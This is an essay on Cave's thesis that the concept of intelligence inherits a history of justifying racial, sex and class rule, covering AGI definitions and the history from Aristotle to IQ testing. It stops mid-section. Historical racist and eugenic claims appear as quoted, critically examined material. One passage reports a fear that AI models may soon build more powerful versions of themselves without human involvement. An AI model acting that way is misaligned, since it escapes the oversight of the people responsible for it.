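# The value-laden history of the concept of intelligence and its use in debates about AGI

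## What the argument says and the terms it uses

For several centuries, Europeans and North Americans who ruled over other people often defended that rule by claiming to have more reason, or more intelligence, than the people they ruled. Some scholars now argue that this past still affects what people hope for and fear from artificial intelligence (AI). Stephen Cave, a philosopher who directs the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, made this case in a short conference paper, *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). He observed that people who write about AI had given plenty of attention to what intelligence is but very little to how the concept has been used. He argued that powerful people have used it to set up hierarchies and to make them look natural.

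Cave had already written in *Intelligence*, a 2017 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, that to call someone intelligent is also to judge what that person may do. He has since returned to the idea in a book with his colleague Kanta Dihal on the origin myths of AI, which he discussed in *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, an episode of The Good Robot, a podcast about feminism and technology.

### The argument in four steps

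Cave does not number his steps, but the reasoning comes apart into four.

1. People long used claims about mental ability to justify hierarchies of race, sex and class.
2. That use left values and associations in the concept of intelligence.
3. Those values and associations persist today.
4. They shape, and may distort, judgments about AI.

Separating these claims helps because they need quite different evidence, and a reader can accept the history without accepting the conclusions Cave draws from it.

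Whether people used claims about mental ability in this way is a question for historians. A treatise that ranks peoples by intellect shows what its writer believed. To show that the ranking was used to justify anything, a historian also needs evidence that someone appealed to it when defending a conquest, a law or a system of schools. Cave's cases run from Aristotle, who thought that people without reason were slaves by nature, to the American psychologists who tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. But Cave says that for most of the two thousand years after Aristotle, Europeans cared more about piety than about intellect, and justified kings by divine or inherited right. He also grants that people used other ideas, such as the contrast between the civilized and the savage, to support the same hierarchies. Historians therefore also have to ask how much people relied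 on intelligence in particular to justify them.

It is harder to show that a concept still carries values from its past, because people can go on using a word without the attitudes that shaped it. "Villain" once meant a farm worker and became an insult through the contempt of the better-off, but nobody who calls a man a villain today thinks any worse of farm workers. Cave's reply, in effect, is that "intelligence" had no long period of neutral use before it was used to rank people. In *Intelligence and the future of artificial intelligence* (Cave and Cammers-Goodwin, 2024), he told his interviewer that the word was not widely used in English until the end of the nineteenth century, and that it became prominent together with intelligence testing. In his paper he ties its rise to eugenics, the programme of improving a population by influencing who has children.

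That timing is suggestive, but two things might have stayed in the concept. One is praise, since "intelligent" is a compliment as well as a description, which makes it what philosophers call a thick concept. The other is a set of associations with particular people (White, male, educated) and with a right to rule. The praise is much easier to establish than the associations. But "healthy" is also a compliment of sorts, and few people conclude that the healthy should govern, so praise alone gives Cave's argument little support.

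Psychologists and sociologists can study whether the bias persists by asking people what they believe or by measuring associations that people will not admit to. Cave acknowledges that this part of his paper is an assumption. He supports it with studies in which groups as different as American college students and Dutch teachers associated racial groups with different degrees of intelligence. These studies are evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence about where it came from, since unequal schools or present-day television could produce the same associations without Victorian science. The source may matter less than it seems to, because associations that people hold now can affect how they think about AI whatever their source, though the long history would then explain less than Cave wants it to.

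The claim about AI is the hardest to test, and it combines two claims. The first is that the associations *shape* judgments, meaning that people without them would see AI differently. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing people or cultures, or by experiment. The second is that the associations *distort* judgments, leaving people further from the truth, and testing that requires some independent idea of what the truth is. If a man fears rule by clever machines only because he grew up among people who thought the clever should rule, he might still be right about the machines.

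In 2020, Cave wrote tentatively that the history of the concept of intelligence "might be" interacting with debates about AI, and that "we can hypothesise" that it has certain effects. He was firmer on the podcast The Good Robot, where he said that the word's racial and gendered past has profound consequences for how people see AI today.

### Five proposed effects

In the 2020 paper, Cave proposes five lines of enquiry into how this history may be affecting AI and the debate around it, and adds that there are surely many more.

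- **Overvaluing intelligence.** Prominent writers on AI treat intelligence as the source of everything good in civilization, which Cave thinks is false and, given the word's past, potentially harmful.
- **Exclusion from the technology industry.** Fields that prize sheer brilliance have fewer women and African Americans, and Cave expects that celebrating intelligence will help to keep them out of AI.
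- **Mastery of nature.** An old association between intelligence, technology and the conquest of nature makes AI look like the answer to problems such as climate change, and may weaken the will to change how people consume.
- **Concern for professional jobs.** Because professionals have long taken intelligence as their distinguishing mark, commentators worry about lawyers whom AI might replace more than about poor and marginalized people, whom Cave expects it to hit harder.
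- **Fear of superintelligence.** People who have absorbed the idea that the cleverer are natural masters will expect much cleverer machines to become masters, and affluent White men, who have gained most from the idea, have most to lose.

One of the five proposed effects, exclusion from the industry, concerns who gets to build AI. A researcher could confirm it from employment figures and psychological studies without learning whether fears of AI are reasonable. The other four concern how people think about AI, and here the history is supposed to explain both inflated hopes and inflated fears. Both could have the same cause, but a theory that predicts both should also predict who will feel which. Cave does this only for fear, which he links to the social position of the people who voice it. Even that link is loose, because the 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists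 that he uses as his example of overvaluing intelligence also warned that creating AI might be the last big event in human history.

### What Cave leaves open

Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence, which he calls complex and contested. He says that the political use some people made of the concept does not discredit psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, as a whole. His history is therefore compatible with evidence that intelligence tests predict school results, and he does not conclude from it that intelligence does not exist.

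Cave does not want to get rid of the word "intelligence", a suggestion he dismisses as quixotic. Parrish and McNeil (2019), in *Stephen Cave contemplates "Intelligence as Ideology"*, reported a talk in which he urged his audience to consider, when they use the concept, whether it is appropriate or whether it is reinforcing privilege. He grants that the worry about skilled occupations may be partly legitimate, but considers it disproportionate.

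### Two senses of "intelligence"

People use the word "intelligence" in two senses. Someone who asks whether there is intelligent life on other planets is asking about a kind of thing, while a teacher who calls one pupil more intelligent than another is comparing amounts. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) calls these the categorical and gradable senses; plainer names are ungraded and graded. Cave's argument concerns only the graded sense, in which intelligence is mental ability that some people supposedly have more of than others.

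The difference matters because only something that comes in degrees can be used to rank people. If every human being has a complete mind, then having a mind may place humans above oysters, but it cannot place one human above another. On The Good Robot, Cave said that Hobbes, Locke and Kant wrote as if everybody had the faculty of reason and people differed only in how far they exercised it, whereas intelligence was, from the start, something people had in different amounts. That contrast is a little too sharp. In his own paper, Cave says that earlier writers sometimes gave related words a graded meaning, and he treats phrases such as "faculty of reason" as part of the same history whenever they refer to a higher mental faculty that comes in degrees.

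"Artificial intelligence", as the name of a field, is mostly ungraded. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give "machine learning is a type of artificial intelligence" as an example of the categorical sense. Talk of "human-level" AI, or of machines more intelligent than any person, is fully graded. The history of ranking probably matters more to that talk than to the everyday label, although Cave thinks the label was also connected to ranking. He says that when the computer scientist John McCarthy and others coined it in 1955, they were benefiting from the interest that intelligence testing had created. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) asks a question much like Cave's about the whole phrase, and traces how people have used the notion of AI to allocate resources and to organize their relations with one another.

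### IQ, AGI and superintelligence

IQ is a score on a battery of mental tests, scaled so that the average of a reference population is 100. One such battery has up to 15 different tasks, among them vocabulary, visual puzzles and repeating a string of digits. Because of the scaling, an IQ records where a person stands among other people. It is not an amount of something, as a weight in kilograms is, and there is no obvious meaning in the remark that a machine has an IQ of 5,000. It also leaves a lot out. Cave quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who writes that the tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, leadership or altruism. (The general factor, or g, which summarizes how scores on different tests go together, is something else again.)

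Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. More specific definitions differ, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists many of them. In 1997, Mark Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain and could replace it in running a factory or planning a battle. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in 2018 as systems that do better than humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system learns new skills, more than by how many it already has.

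*A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and gives machines the same kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people. Machines get a score from 0 to 100%, where 100% counts as AGI. The link with the history of intelligence is direct here, because methods from human mental testing are now used to measure machines.

A system might pass one of these tests and fail another, and which failure matters depends on what people want the system for. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes roughly this point. Its central claim is that definitions of AGI always rest on assumptions about what some group of people finds valuable. The definitions can also share an assumption. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) identifies the belief that general intelligence is extraordinarily valuable, which AI researchers hold so widely that they seldom examine it.

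Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all mental tasks, which is close to the definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers defined a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His definition uses only the graded sense of intelligence, with mice, humans and a hypothetical superintelligence on a single scale.

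*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, sets a lower threshold for superintelligence. Its definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes most of what others call AGI. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill therefore treats high intelligence and the power to dominate as alternative tests for superintelligence. Cave wants people to examine the connection between the two more carefully.

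By the end of November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and was speeding up scientific research more generally. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that models may soon build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. Amodei has delayed training the company's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend.

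On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. The bill from Sanders and Casar would go further and ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), Sanders plans to try again in January 2027, this time with a Senate majority behind him. In a Politico poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), about two in three Americans see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

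## Reason as a ground for rule, from Aristotle to the colonial empires

The oldest claim in Cave's history is that people with greater mental ability have a right to rule people with less. This is easily confused with the safer claim that mental ability helps a ruler to rule well. If someone has a right to rule, other people owe that person obedience and are not wronged when the ruler forces them to obey. Being good at ruling does not by itself give someone that right. The philosopher David Estlund made this point in *Democratic Authority* (2008) by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A retired judge, for example, may understand the law better than anyone still on the bench, but nobody has to follow her rulings.

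The claim that people who reason better have a right to rule others depends on a further premise. Its defenders have usually added that rule by the wise is good for the less wise, or that nature intends it.

### Aristotle on who can deliberate

In the *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle was answering Greeks who, he reports, thought slavery unjust because only law and force make one man a slave and another free. He grants them a good deal, including that capture in an unjust war does not truly make a man a slave. He therefore has to find people whom it would be right to enslave whatever the law said, and his argument in Book I runs roughly as follows.

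1. In anything made up of parts, one part rules and another obeys. The soul rules the body, and reason ought to rule the appetites.
2. This arrangement is natural and good for both sides. Even tame animals are better off under human rule, because people keep them safe.
3. Some human beings stand as far below others as the body stands below the soul. They can follow another person's reasoning but have none of their own.
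4. Such people are slaves by nature, and for them slavery is "both expedient and right".

*Aristotle's Defense of Slavery* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2019) explains that Aristotle assumes just social norms must reflect what is natural. His moral case for slavery depends mostly on this assumption. He identifies the natural rulers by their capacity to reason.

Aristotle held that slaves lack the deliberative faculty, the part of the soul with which a person works out what to do. He assigned each member of a household a different kind of ruler.

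| | Share in reason | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slaves | No deliberative faculty, though they can follow reasons | A master's rule over a living possession |
| Women | The faculty is there, but "without authority" | A husband's "constitutional" rule, as among citizens, except that the wife never gets a turn |
| Children | The faculty is there, but immature | A father's rule, like a king's |
| Animals | They act on instinct and cannot follow reasons | Human use, for work, food and clothing |

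Aristotle does not explain what "without authority" means. Some readers think he meant that a woman's feelings override her deliberation. Others think he meant that men will not act on what she decides, in which case her subjection causes the defect that is supposed to justify it.

Aristotle argues that war against people he considers slaves by nature who refuse to submit is "naturally just", and he classes it with hunting.

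Someone could accept Aristotle's psychology without concluding, as he does, that people who need guidance can be owned. *Aristotle's Irredeemable Ableism*, an article in Church Life Journal, points out that people who deliberate badly might do well to defer to others on some matters but not on everything. A friar under a vow of obedience and a citizen under the law both take direction without being anyone's property.

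Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, argues that Aristotle's natural slave lacks only the ability to fit particular aims into a plan for living well as a whole, and may in every other respect be "extremely intelligent". Heath points out that Aristotle counted non-Greeks in general as natural slaves, yet credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics and must have known that the Persians had managed the logistics of invading Greece. Lockwood, in *Aristotle's Politics on Greeks and non-Greeks*, goes further and denies that Aristotle ranked Greeks as a group above everybody else. Aristotle, after all, preferred the constitution of Carthage to those of Sparta and Crete.

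Aristotle argues in Book VII of the *Politics* that a people needs both intelligence and spirit to stay free and govern others. He writes that the peoples of Asia are "intelligent and inventive" but lack spirit, and so live in subjection. The peoples of cold Europe have plenty of spirit but little intelligence, so they stay free but cannot govern others. Only the Greeks have both. The passage fits badly with any picture of Aristotle as the founder of rule by the clever, because it treats intelligence without spirit as a cause of subjection. It also classes northern Europeans, who later borrowed the theory, as unable to govern others.

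### Plato's rulers

Plato, Aristotle's teacher, came closer to advocating rule by the clever. In the *Republic* he gave power to philosophers, who must love the truth, learn quickly and have a good memory. Cave notes that this was a radical proposal, whereas Aristotle was defending arrangements that already existed.

Plato argued that the most competent people should rule. Sailors who chose a captain for his popularity and ignored his knowledge of navigation would soon wreck the ship, and he thought cities were choosing their rulers in much the same way. He also set conditions that few actual ruling classes would have accepted. His rulers own no property and train until they are fifty. Women can qualify, and rulers' children who lack the talent drop to a lower class.

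A well-known objection to the comparison with a ship is that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but the passengers decide which port they want. Plato answered that philosophers know what is good, and so know the destination too. For anyone who doubts that such knowledge exists, the comparison may justify hiring philosophers, but it doesn't establish a duty to obey them.

### Why piety and birth counted for more

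For most of the next two thousand years, few rulers in Europe based their claim to rule on intellect. One reason is that hardly anybody in western Europe could read Aristotle's argument until the *Politics* was translated into Latin in about 1260. Slave owners had not needed the argument, since Roman jurists had called slavery contrary to nature but upheld it as a custom common to all nations.

Christian writers also had reasons to distrust the idea that superior reason entitles some people to rule others. Saint Paul taught that God had chosen the foolish to shame the wise. Augustine, writing in the early fifth century, held that God gave all humans, as rational beings, dominion over animals but not over one another. He explained slavery as a punishment for sin.

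Kings, meanwhile, inherited their thrones regardless of ability. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was nine months old. Inheritance had a practical advantage over merit, because people can usually agree on who is the eldest son, while any ambitious nobleman can think himself the wisest.

Throughout those centuries Europe had serfs, slaves and legally subordinate wives, and Europeans justified these arrangements mostly on grounds other than intellect. This counts against the idea that ranking people by intellect was essential to European hierarchy.

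### Valladolid, 1550–51

Cave dates the return of Aristotle's argument to the seventeenth century, when republicans needed a principle to replace birth as the basis for rule and colonizers needed an excuse for conquest. In the Spanish empire it came back earlier. In 1510 John Mair, a Scottish theologian in Paris, applied the theory of natural slavery to the people of the Caribbean. In 1550 Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, halted new conquests in the Americas while a panel of jurists and theologians met at Valladolid to consider whether they were just.

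Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who had recently translated Aristotle's *Politics* into Latin, defended Spain's wars of conquest in the Americas. He wrote that the Indians were as inferior to the Spaniards in prudence, talent and virtue as children are to adults and women to men. He thought their cities and trade proved only that they were not bears or monkeys. He also argued that Spain should punish idolatry and human sacrifice, save the victims, and clear the way for missionaries. These three arguments did not depend on any view about Indian minds.

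Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapas, replied by reading aloud for five days. He disputed the facts, describing the Indians' laws, cities and crafts. He argued that human beings who lacked reason were rare accidents of nature, and that God would not have made whole nations of them. He also rejected the inference, writing "Good-bye, Aristotle!" Even if such people existed, he argued, Christians would have to win them over gently, because Christ had commanded them to love their neighbours.

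The judges seem never to have issued a joint verdict. Spain had held Mexico for almost thirty years by the time of the debate, so Aristotle cannot have been the reason for taking it. The debate is still good evidence for the first step of Cave's argument, because in it a man defended a conquest by appealing to mental inferiority, in front of people whose advice the king had asked for.

### Talent, barbarians and machines

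In a letter to John Adams in 1813, Thomas Jefferson wrote that there was "a natural aristocracy among men", founded on virtue and talents. Cave takes the phrase as a sign that intellect was replacing birth as the ground of authority. This is half right, because Jefferson wanted talented people in office but wanted voters to put them there, so their power would come from election rather than from talent itself.

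Jefferson was less scrupulous about enslaved people, who had no vote. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), he suspected that Black people were inferior in mind and called this possible difference "of faculty" an obstacle to freeing them. Yet in 1809 he wrote to Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who had published a book on the achievements of Black writers, that talent was no measure of anybody's rights. Although Isaac Newton surpassed other people in understanding, Jefferson wrote, he "was not therefore lord of the person or property of others". Jefferson still went on owning slaves, which suggests that he did not need the argument from intellect to keep them.

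In 1849 the historian Thomas Carlyle put the argument plainly when he told the freed slaves of the West Indies that they had to be "servants to those that are born wiser than you". John Stuart Mill replied a few weeks later that even if Whites were born "ever so superior in intelligence", it would still be monstrous to claim that this gave them a right to subdue Blacks by force. He added that about half of the people who had thought about the subject doubted or denied that Whites were born wiser. Cave says it is hard to find a European or North American of the period who wrote about race without asserting White intellectual superiority. If he means inborn superiority, Mill's remark suggests that Cave is overstating the consensus.

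Mill nevertheless made an exception of his own in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", as long as it aims at their improvement and actually brings it about. He had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which governed much of India. His view differs from Carlyle's because he justified despotism only if it improved people, and because he treated barbarism as a stage of society that peoples can leave behind. In practice the difference was smaller, since the despot also judged when the improvement was complete.

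The historian Michael Adas's influential *Machines as the Measure of Men* (1989) describes how Europeans decided who was backward. Early European travellers judged foreigners chiefly by religion, and many admired what they saw in China and India. As Europe industrialized during the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, science and machinery became the main standard. Europeans took steam engines and railways as proof that they had better minds, which they treated as a reason to rule. Cave quotes Adas on the Victorian clergyman Frederic Farrar, who excused the destruction of "primitive peoples" by arguing that they had not "added one iota" to the world's knowledge.

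Judging people's minds by their machines was poor reasoning. The English had no railways in 1700 and thousands of miles of them by 1860, and nobody thinks their brains changed much in between. Adas also gave racial theory a smaller role than one might expect from Cave's summary. Many of the officials who measured peoples by their machines thought that Africans and Asians could learn to build them, and justified empire as a kind of schooling. Colonists also claimed, as Cave described on The Good Robot, that they would be the first to cultivate the land properly, which is an argument about farming more than intellect.

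### Disputing the facts or the inference

Most critics of these hierarchies disputed the factual claims used to justify them. François Poulain de la Barre, a follower of Descartes, argued in 1673 that "the mind has no sex" and that women knew less than men because men had kept them from studying. Mary Wollstonecraft made a similar case about education in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), where she asked who had made man the exclusive judge "if woman partake with him the gift of reason".

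In a speech of 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, refused to argue that slaves were rational beings. He said slaveholders had already conceded the point by passing laws that punished slaves for crimes and forbade anyone to teach them to read, since no such laws existed for animals.

Replies of this kind can succeed without challenging the inference from superior reason to a right to rule. Wollstonecraft thought that reason raises humans above animals, so she accepted it as a basis for higher standing and claimed that standing for women too. If equal rights depend on equal reason, anyone who can show unequal reason can argue for unequal rights. Jefferson's remark about Newton and Mill's answer to Carlyle avoid this problem because they would hold even if the alleged inequality were real.

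### Is this a history of intelligence?

Hardly any of these writers used the word "intelligence". Aristotle wrote about deliberation, Sepúlveda about prudence and idolatry, and Mill, in *On Liberty*, about civilization. Treating their arguments as the history of one concept may be anachronistic.

In *A History of Intelligence and “Intellectual Disability”*, Goodey (2011) argues that intelligence is a fairly recent idea and that Greek thought differs profoundly from modern psychology. According to a review by Ydesen, Goodey treats Plato and Aristotle as outsiders to the history of modern psychological concepts, not as ancestors. Goodey points out that the Greek term for the deliberative faculty was originally the name for the theatre seats of the city's ruling council. On Goodey's reading, a slave lacks the faculty much as he lacks a seat, because his place in the community gives him no use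 for it. This reading is a helpful correction to the idea that Aristotle was measuring something like IQ. But if it were a complete account, Aristotle's argument would be circular, because he would be justifying the slave's position by a lack that consists in having that position.

Cave says in his *Aeon* essay that "intelligence" has no direct equivalent in ancient Greek. He addresses this with a test from his 2020 paper, under which an older concept counts as related if it refers to a higher mental faculty and if, at least in the context, that faculty comes in degrees.

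Plato's quick learners, Jefferson's "talents", Carlyle's "born wiser" and Sepúlveda's comparison of Indians to children in talent are all clearly about intelligence. Mill's barbarians are a doubtful case, because he was describing a condition of society, and a very clever person might live in such a society. The arguments from idolatry, human sacrifice and unploughed land are not about intelligence.

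Aristotle is a questionable choice as Cave's earliest example of a graded ranking. Cave says Aristotle thought some people possess more reason than others, but Aristotle insists that the difference between ruler and subject is one of kind, "which the difference of more and less never is". A few lines later, Benjamin Jowett's English translation does say that the parts of the soul are present "in different degrees", but the Greek word there means only "differently".

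Cave's conditions therefore answer the objection that the word is missing, but they are loose. Prudence, wit and wisdom would all meet them, though these differ from one another, since a person can be witty without being wise. Meeting the conditions shows that a concept is similar to intelligence, not that the modern concept inherited anything from it. To show inheritance, a historian needs to find people who restated the old argument in the new vocabulary. Sepúlveda's debt to Aristotle is documented, but he wrote in terms of prudence and talent. The exchange between Carlyle and Mill comes closer. Carlyle wrote "wiser", and Mill answered him about "intelligence" as if the two words meant the same. That was nineteen years before Francis Galton published *Hereditary Genius*. At least one prominent writer was therefore using the word in a dispute about who may rule whom before Galton tried to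 measure mental ability directly, though researchers had already measured skulls as a stand-in for it.

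## Intelligence as a measured quantity: from skulls to IQ tests

People who measured skulls hoped to use numbers to settle disputes like the one between Carlyle and Mill. In the 1830s and 1840s Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician, gathered hundreds of skulls from around the world. He filled each one with seed, and later with lead shot, and took the volume as an estimate of brain size. His averages by race were highest for White people, and defenders of slavery welcomed the result.

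The method assumes that a bigger brain is a cleverer one. Mill mocked this assumption in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), pointing out that it would make an elephant or a whale far cleverer than any human. George Romanes, a biologist and friend of Charles Darwin, still argued in 1887 that because women's brains weighed about five ounces less than men's, one should expect women to have markedly less intellectual power. He thought it would take many centuries for women to gain the missing five ounces through heredity.

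Cave writes that skull measurement had collapsed by the middle of the nineteenth century, but Romanes's essay suggests that the idea behind it lasted decades longer. Alice Lee, a London statistician, weakened that idea further in 1901. She had measured the heads of anatomists at a professional meeting and calculated their skull capacity. Some eminent men had smaller skulls than some of the women students she had also measured. Brain-scan studies have since found a link between brain volume and test scores that is real but too weak to be of much use for judging any one person.

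### The dispute over Morton's skulls

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould made Morton his chief example of a scientist whose prejudice had affected his data. When Morton changed from seed to shot, his average for African skulls rose by 5.4 cubic inches and his average for White skulls by only 1.8. Gould suspected that Morton had unconsciously packed the seed more tightly into White skulls.

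*The Mismeasure of Science* (Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues, 2011) reported new measurements of 308 of the skulls. It found that Morton had made few serious errors and that these did not favour White people. *Morton, Gould, and Bias* (Weisberg and Paul, 2016) replied that this missed the point, because Gould had trusted the measurements made with shot and doubted only those made with seed.

Paul Wolff Mitchell then found Morton's lost notes, which contained seed measurements for individual skulls. In *The fault in his seeds* (2018), he concluded that the measurements do not support Gould's charge. But he also compared Morton with the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann, who had similar data. Tiedemann concluded from the overlap between races that they were equal, while Morton took the averages as evidence that they were not. Gould seems to have been wrong about the measuring but right that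 Morton's beliefs about race affected his science, though the effect was on how Morton interpreted the figures.

### Galton's grades

Francis Galton, a cousin of Darwin, set out in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) to show that ability runs in families. He had no test of ability, so he used reputation as his measure. He found far more eminent people among the relatives of judges, statesmen, writers and scientists than chance would produce. Of 286 English judges, more than one in nine had a father, son or brother who was also a judge.

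An obvious explanation is that judges can help their sons' careers. Galton argued against this by pointing to Italy, where popes advanced their nephews. He said the men who had risen through this nepotism had not distinguished themselves, but admitted that he had not studied their families very carefully.

To turn reputation into a number, Galton borrowed the bell-shaped curve that the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet had applied to people. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, explains that astronomers used the curve for errors in measuring a star's position, with the true value in the middle. Quetelet therefore treated the average man as the ideal and everyone else as a deviation from it. Galton kept the curve but put the ideal at the far right. He divided ability into seven grades above the average, A to G, with class X for the very few beyond G. Grade C contained one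 man in 16, and grade D one in 64.

Galton then graded races. He conceded that a fair comparison would need Black Americans who had suffered no "social disabilities", and that he had only "much rougher data". He judged that Toussaint L'Ouverture, who led the Haitian revolution, belonged in grade F. He reasoned that men like Toussaint were as rare among Black people as men of grade X were among Whites, and concluded that Black people stood at least two grades lower. He supported this with his impressions of Black merchants and African chiefs. He used similar reasoning to place the ancient Athenians nearly two grades above the English of his own day.

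Galton coined the term "eugenics" in 1883. Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* quotes him as saying that its "most merciful form" was to look for superior strains and favour them, so that their descendants would eventually outnumber everyone else's.

Galton also tried to measure intelligence directly, by testing eyesight, hearing and reaction time. He believed that intelligence depended on sharp senses (Minton, 1998, *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level*). The approach had failed by 1901, when Clark Wissler at Columbia University found that scores on such tests were almost unrelated to students' grades.

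*Examining Psychology's Contributions to the Belief in Racial Hierarchy* (Faye, Bazar and colleagues, 2021), a review commissioned by the American Psychological Association, describes an 1895 study in which Black and Native American participants reacted faster than White participants. The study's author decided that quick reactions were primitive and that White people were slower because they were thinking more.

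### Binet's test and the invention of IQ

The French psychologist Alfred Binet had measured schoolchildren's heads too, and found little difference between those of the best and worst pupils. He and his colleague Théodore Simon then built a test from short tasks of increasing difficulty, starting with following a lighted match with the eyes and telling a piece of chocolate from a block of wood. They wanted to find children who needed special teaching, and to stop doctors from diagnosing children after listening to the parents and scarcely looking at the child.

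In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) wrote that an examiner using his scale should establish only the child's present state, without asking what had caused it or predicting the child's future. He left open whether a backward child could improve. He also denied that the scale measured intelligence in the proper sense, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid against one another as lengths can.

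Cave says that Binet's test was not designed for fine gradations or rankings. This slightly understates Binet's ambitions, because he called his scale "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences" and expected it to show by how many degrees one person stood above another. He also believed that he had separated "natural intelligence" from schooling, a claim that many later testers made but few could justify.

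In 1908 Binet and Simon grouped the tasks in their intelligence test by the age at which most children could do them, which gave each child a mental age. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, multiplied the result by 100 and called it IQ. An eight-year-old who can do what most ten-year-olds can do therefore has an IQ of 10 ÷ 8 × 100 = 125.

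Dividing mental age by actual age treats a year of mental age as a fixed unit, like a centimetre, though Binet had said it was not one. The ratio is also unsuitable for adults, because scores on the test tasks stop rising some time in the teens and the ratio would then fall with each birthday. Modern tests instead compare people with others of their own age.

Henry Goddard, who directed research at a school for the "feeble-minded" in Vineland, New Jersey, brought Binet's test to the United States. He coined the word "moron" and treated feeble-mindedness as hereditary. Terman's 1916 revision of the test, the Stanford-Binet, added tasks and extended the scale to adults.

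Both men wanted to use the results to run society. Owen (1984), in *Inventing The SAT*, quotes Terman's prediction that testing would end up "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness". Terman also expected psychologists to discover the minimum IQ for each leading occupation. Goddard told Princeton students in 1919 that a workman might have the intelligence of a ten-year-old while they had that of a twenty-year-old, and that it was absurd to demand for him a home like theirs. This is the argument from mental ability to social rank about as plainly as anyone has put it. (By 1928 Goddard had changed his mind about much of this, including whether feeble-mindedness was incurable.)

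### Ellis Island and the army

In 1913 Goddard's staff spent two and a half months testing immigrants at Ellis Island. The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917) reports that government doctors had already removed everyone they recognized as mentally defective, and that the psychologists then removed people who were obviously intelligent. That left 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians. Goddard excluded eight children and tested most of the others through interpreters.

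In the first group Goddard analysed, 25 of the 30 adults scored as feeble-minded. (The magazine calls them Russians, but 30 is its own count of the adult Jews.) He found this hard to believe, so he kept only the questions that at least three-quarters of the immigrants had passed. About 40% still failed. One question he threw out asked people to define common objects, and "to ride" was not an adequate definition of a horse.

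The claim that 40% of all immigrants were feeble-minded appeared in the magazine's headline, but Goddard did not make it himself, as Econlib (2011) points out. Government doctors at Ellis Island still took notice. Deportations for feeble-mindedness rose by about 350% in 1913 and 570% in 1914, compared with the five years before. Two years later, Goddard's staff looked for fifty of the immigrants and found or heard of only five, who were apparently doing well.

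When the United States entered the First World War, the psychologist Robert Yerkes persuaded the army to test its recruits so it could assign them to suitable jobs. Men who could read took a written test called Alpha. It asked whether Crisco was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food, and what sport or art had made Christy Mathewson famous (he was a baseball player). Men who could not read English took Beta, which used pictures and mazes. The examiners gave the instructions in mime and walked around shouting "hurry up".

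In a passage reprinted in New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*, Gould reports average mental ages of about 13 for White American recruits, 11.34 for Russian immigrants, 11.01 for Italians, 10.74 for Poles and 10.41 for Black recruits. Alarmed commentators warned that the country was becoming a nation of morons. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann replied that the average adult cannot have less than average adult intelligence. If the army's figures were right, Terman had set the adult standard too high.

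Gould thought that the Army Beta test could not have measured intelligence at all. Russell Warne and his colleagues dispute this in *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (2019). They gave the test to present-day students and concluded that it was well designed for its time and did measure intelligence. This is a fair correction to Gould, but students have been taking tests since they were small, so their results are weaker evidence of what the test measured in a farmhand who had hardly held a pencil.

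### Brigham's ranking and the law of 1924

Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the army tests, used the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to rank what he took to be four races. He put "Nordics" at the top, Black Americans at the bottom, and "Alpines" and "Mediterraneans" in between, nearer the bottom. His samples consisted of 81,465 White men born in the United States, 12,492 immigrants and 23,596 Black men.

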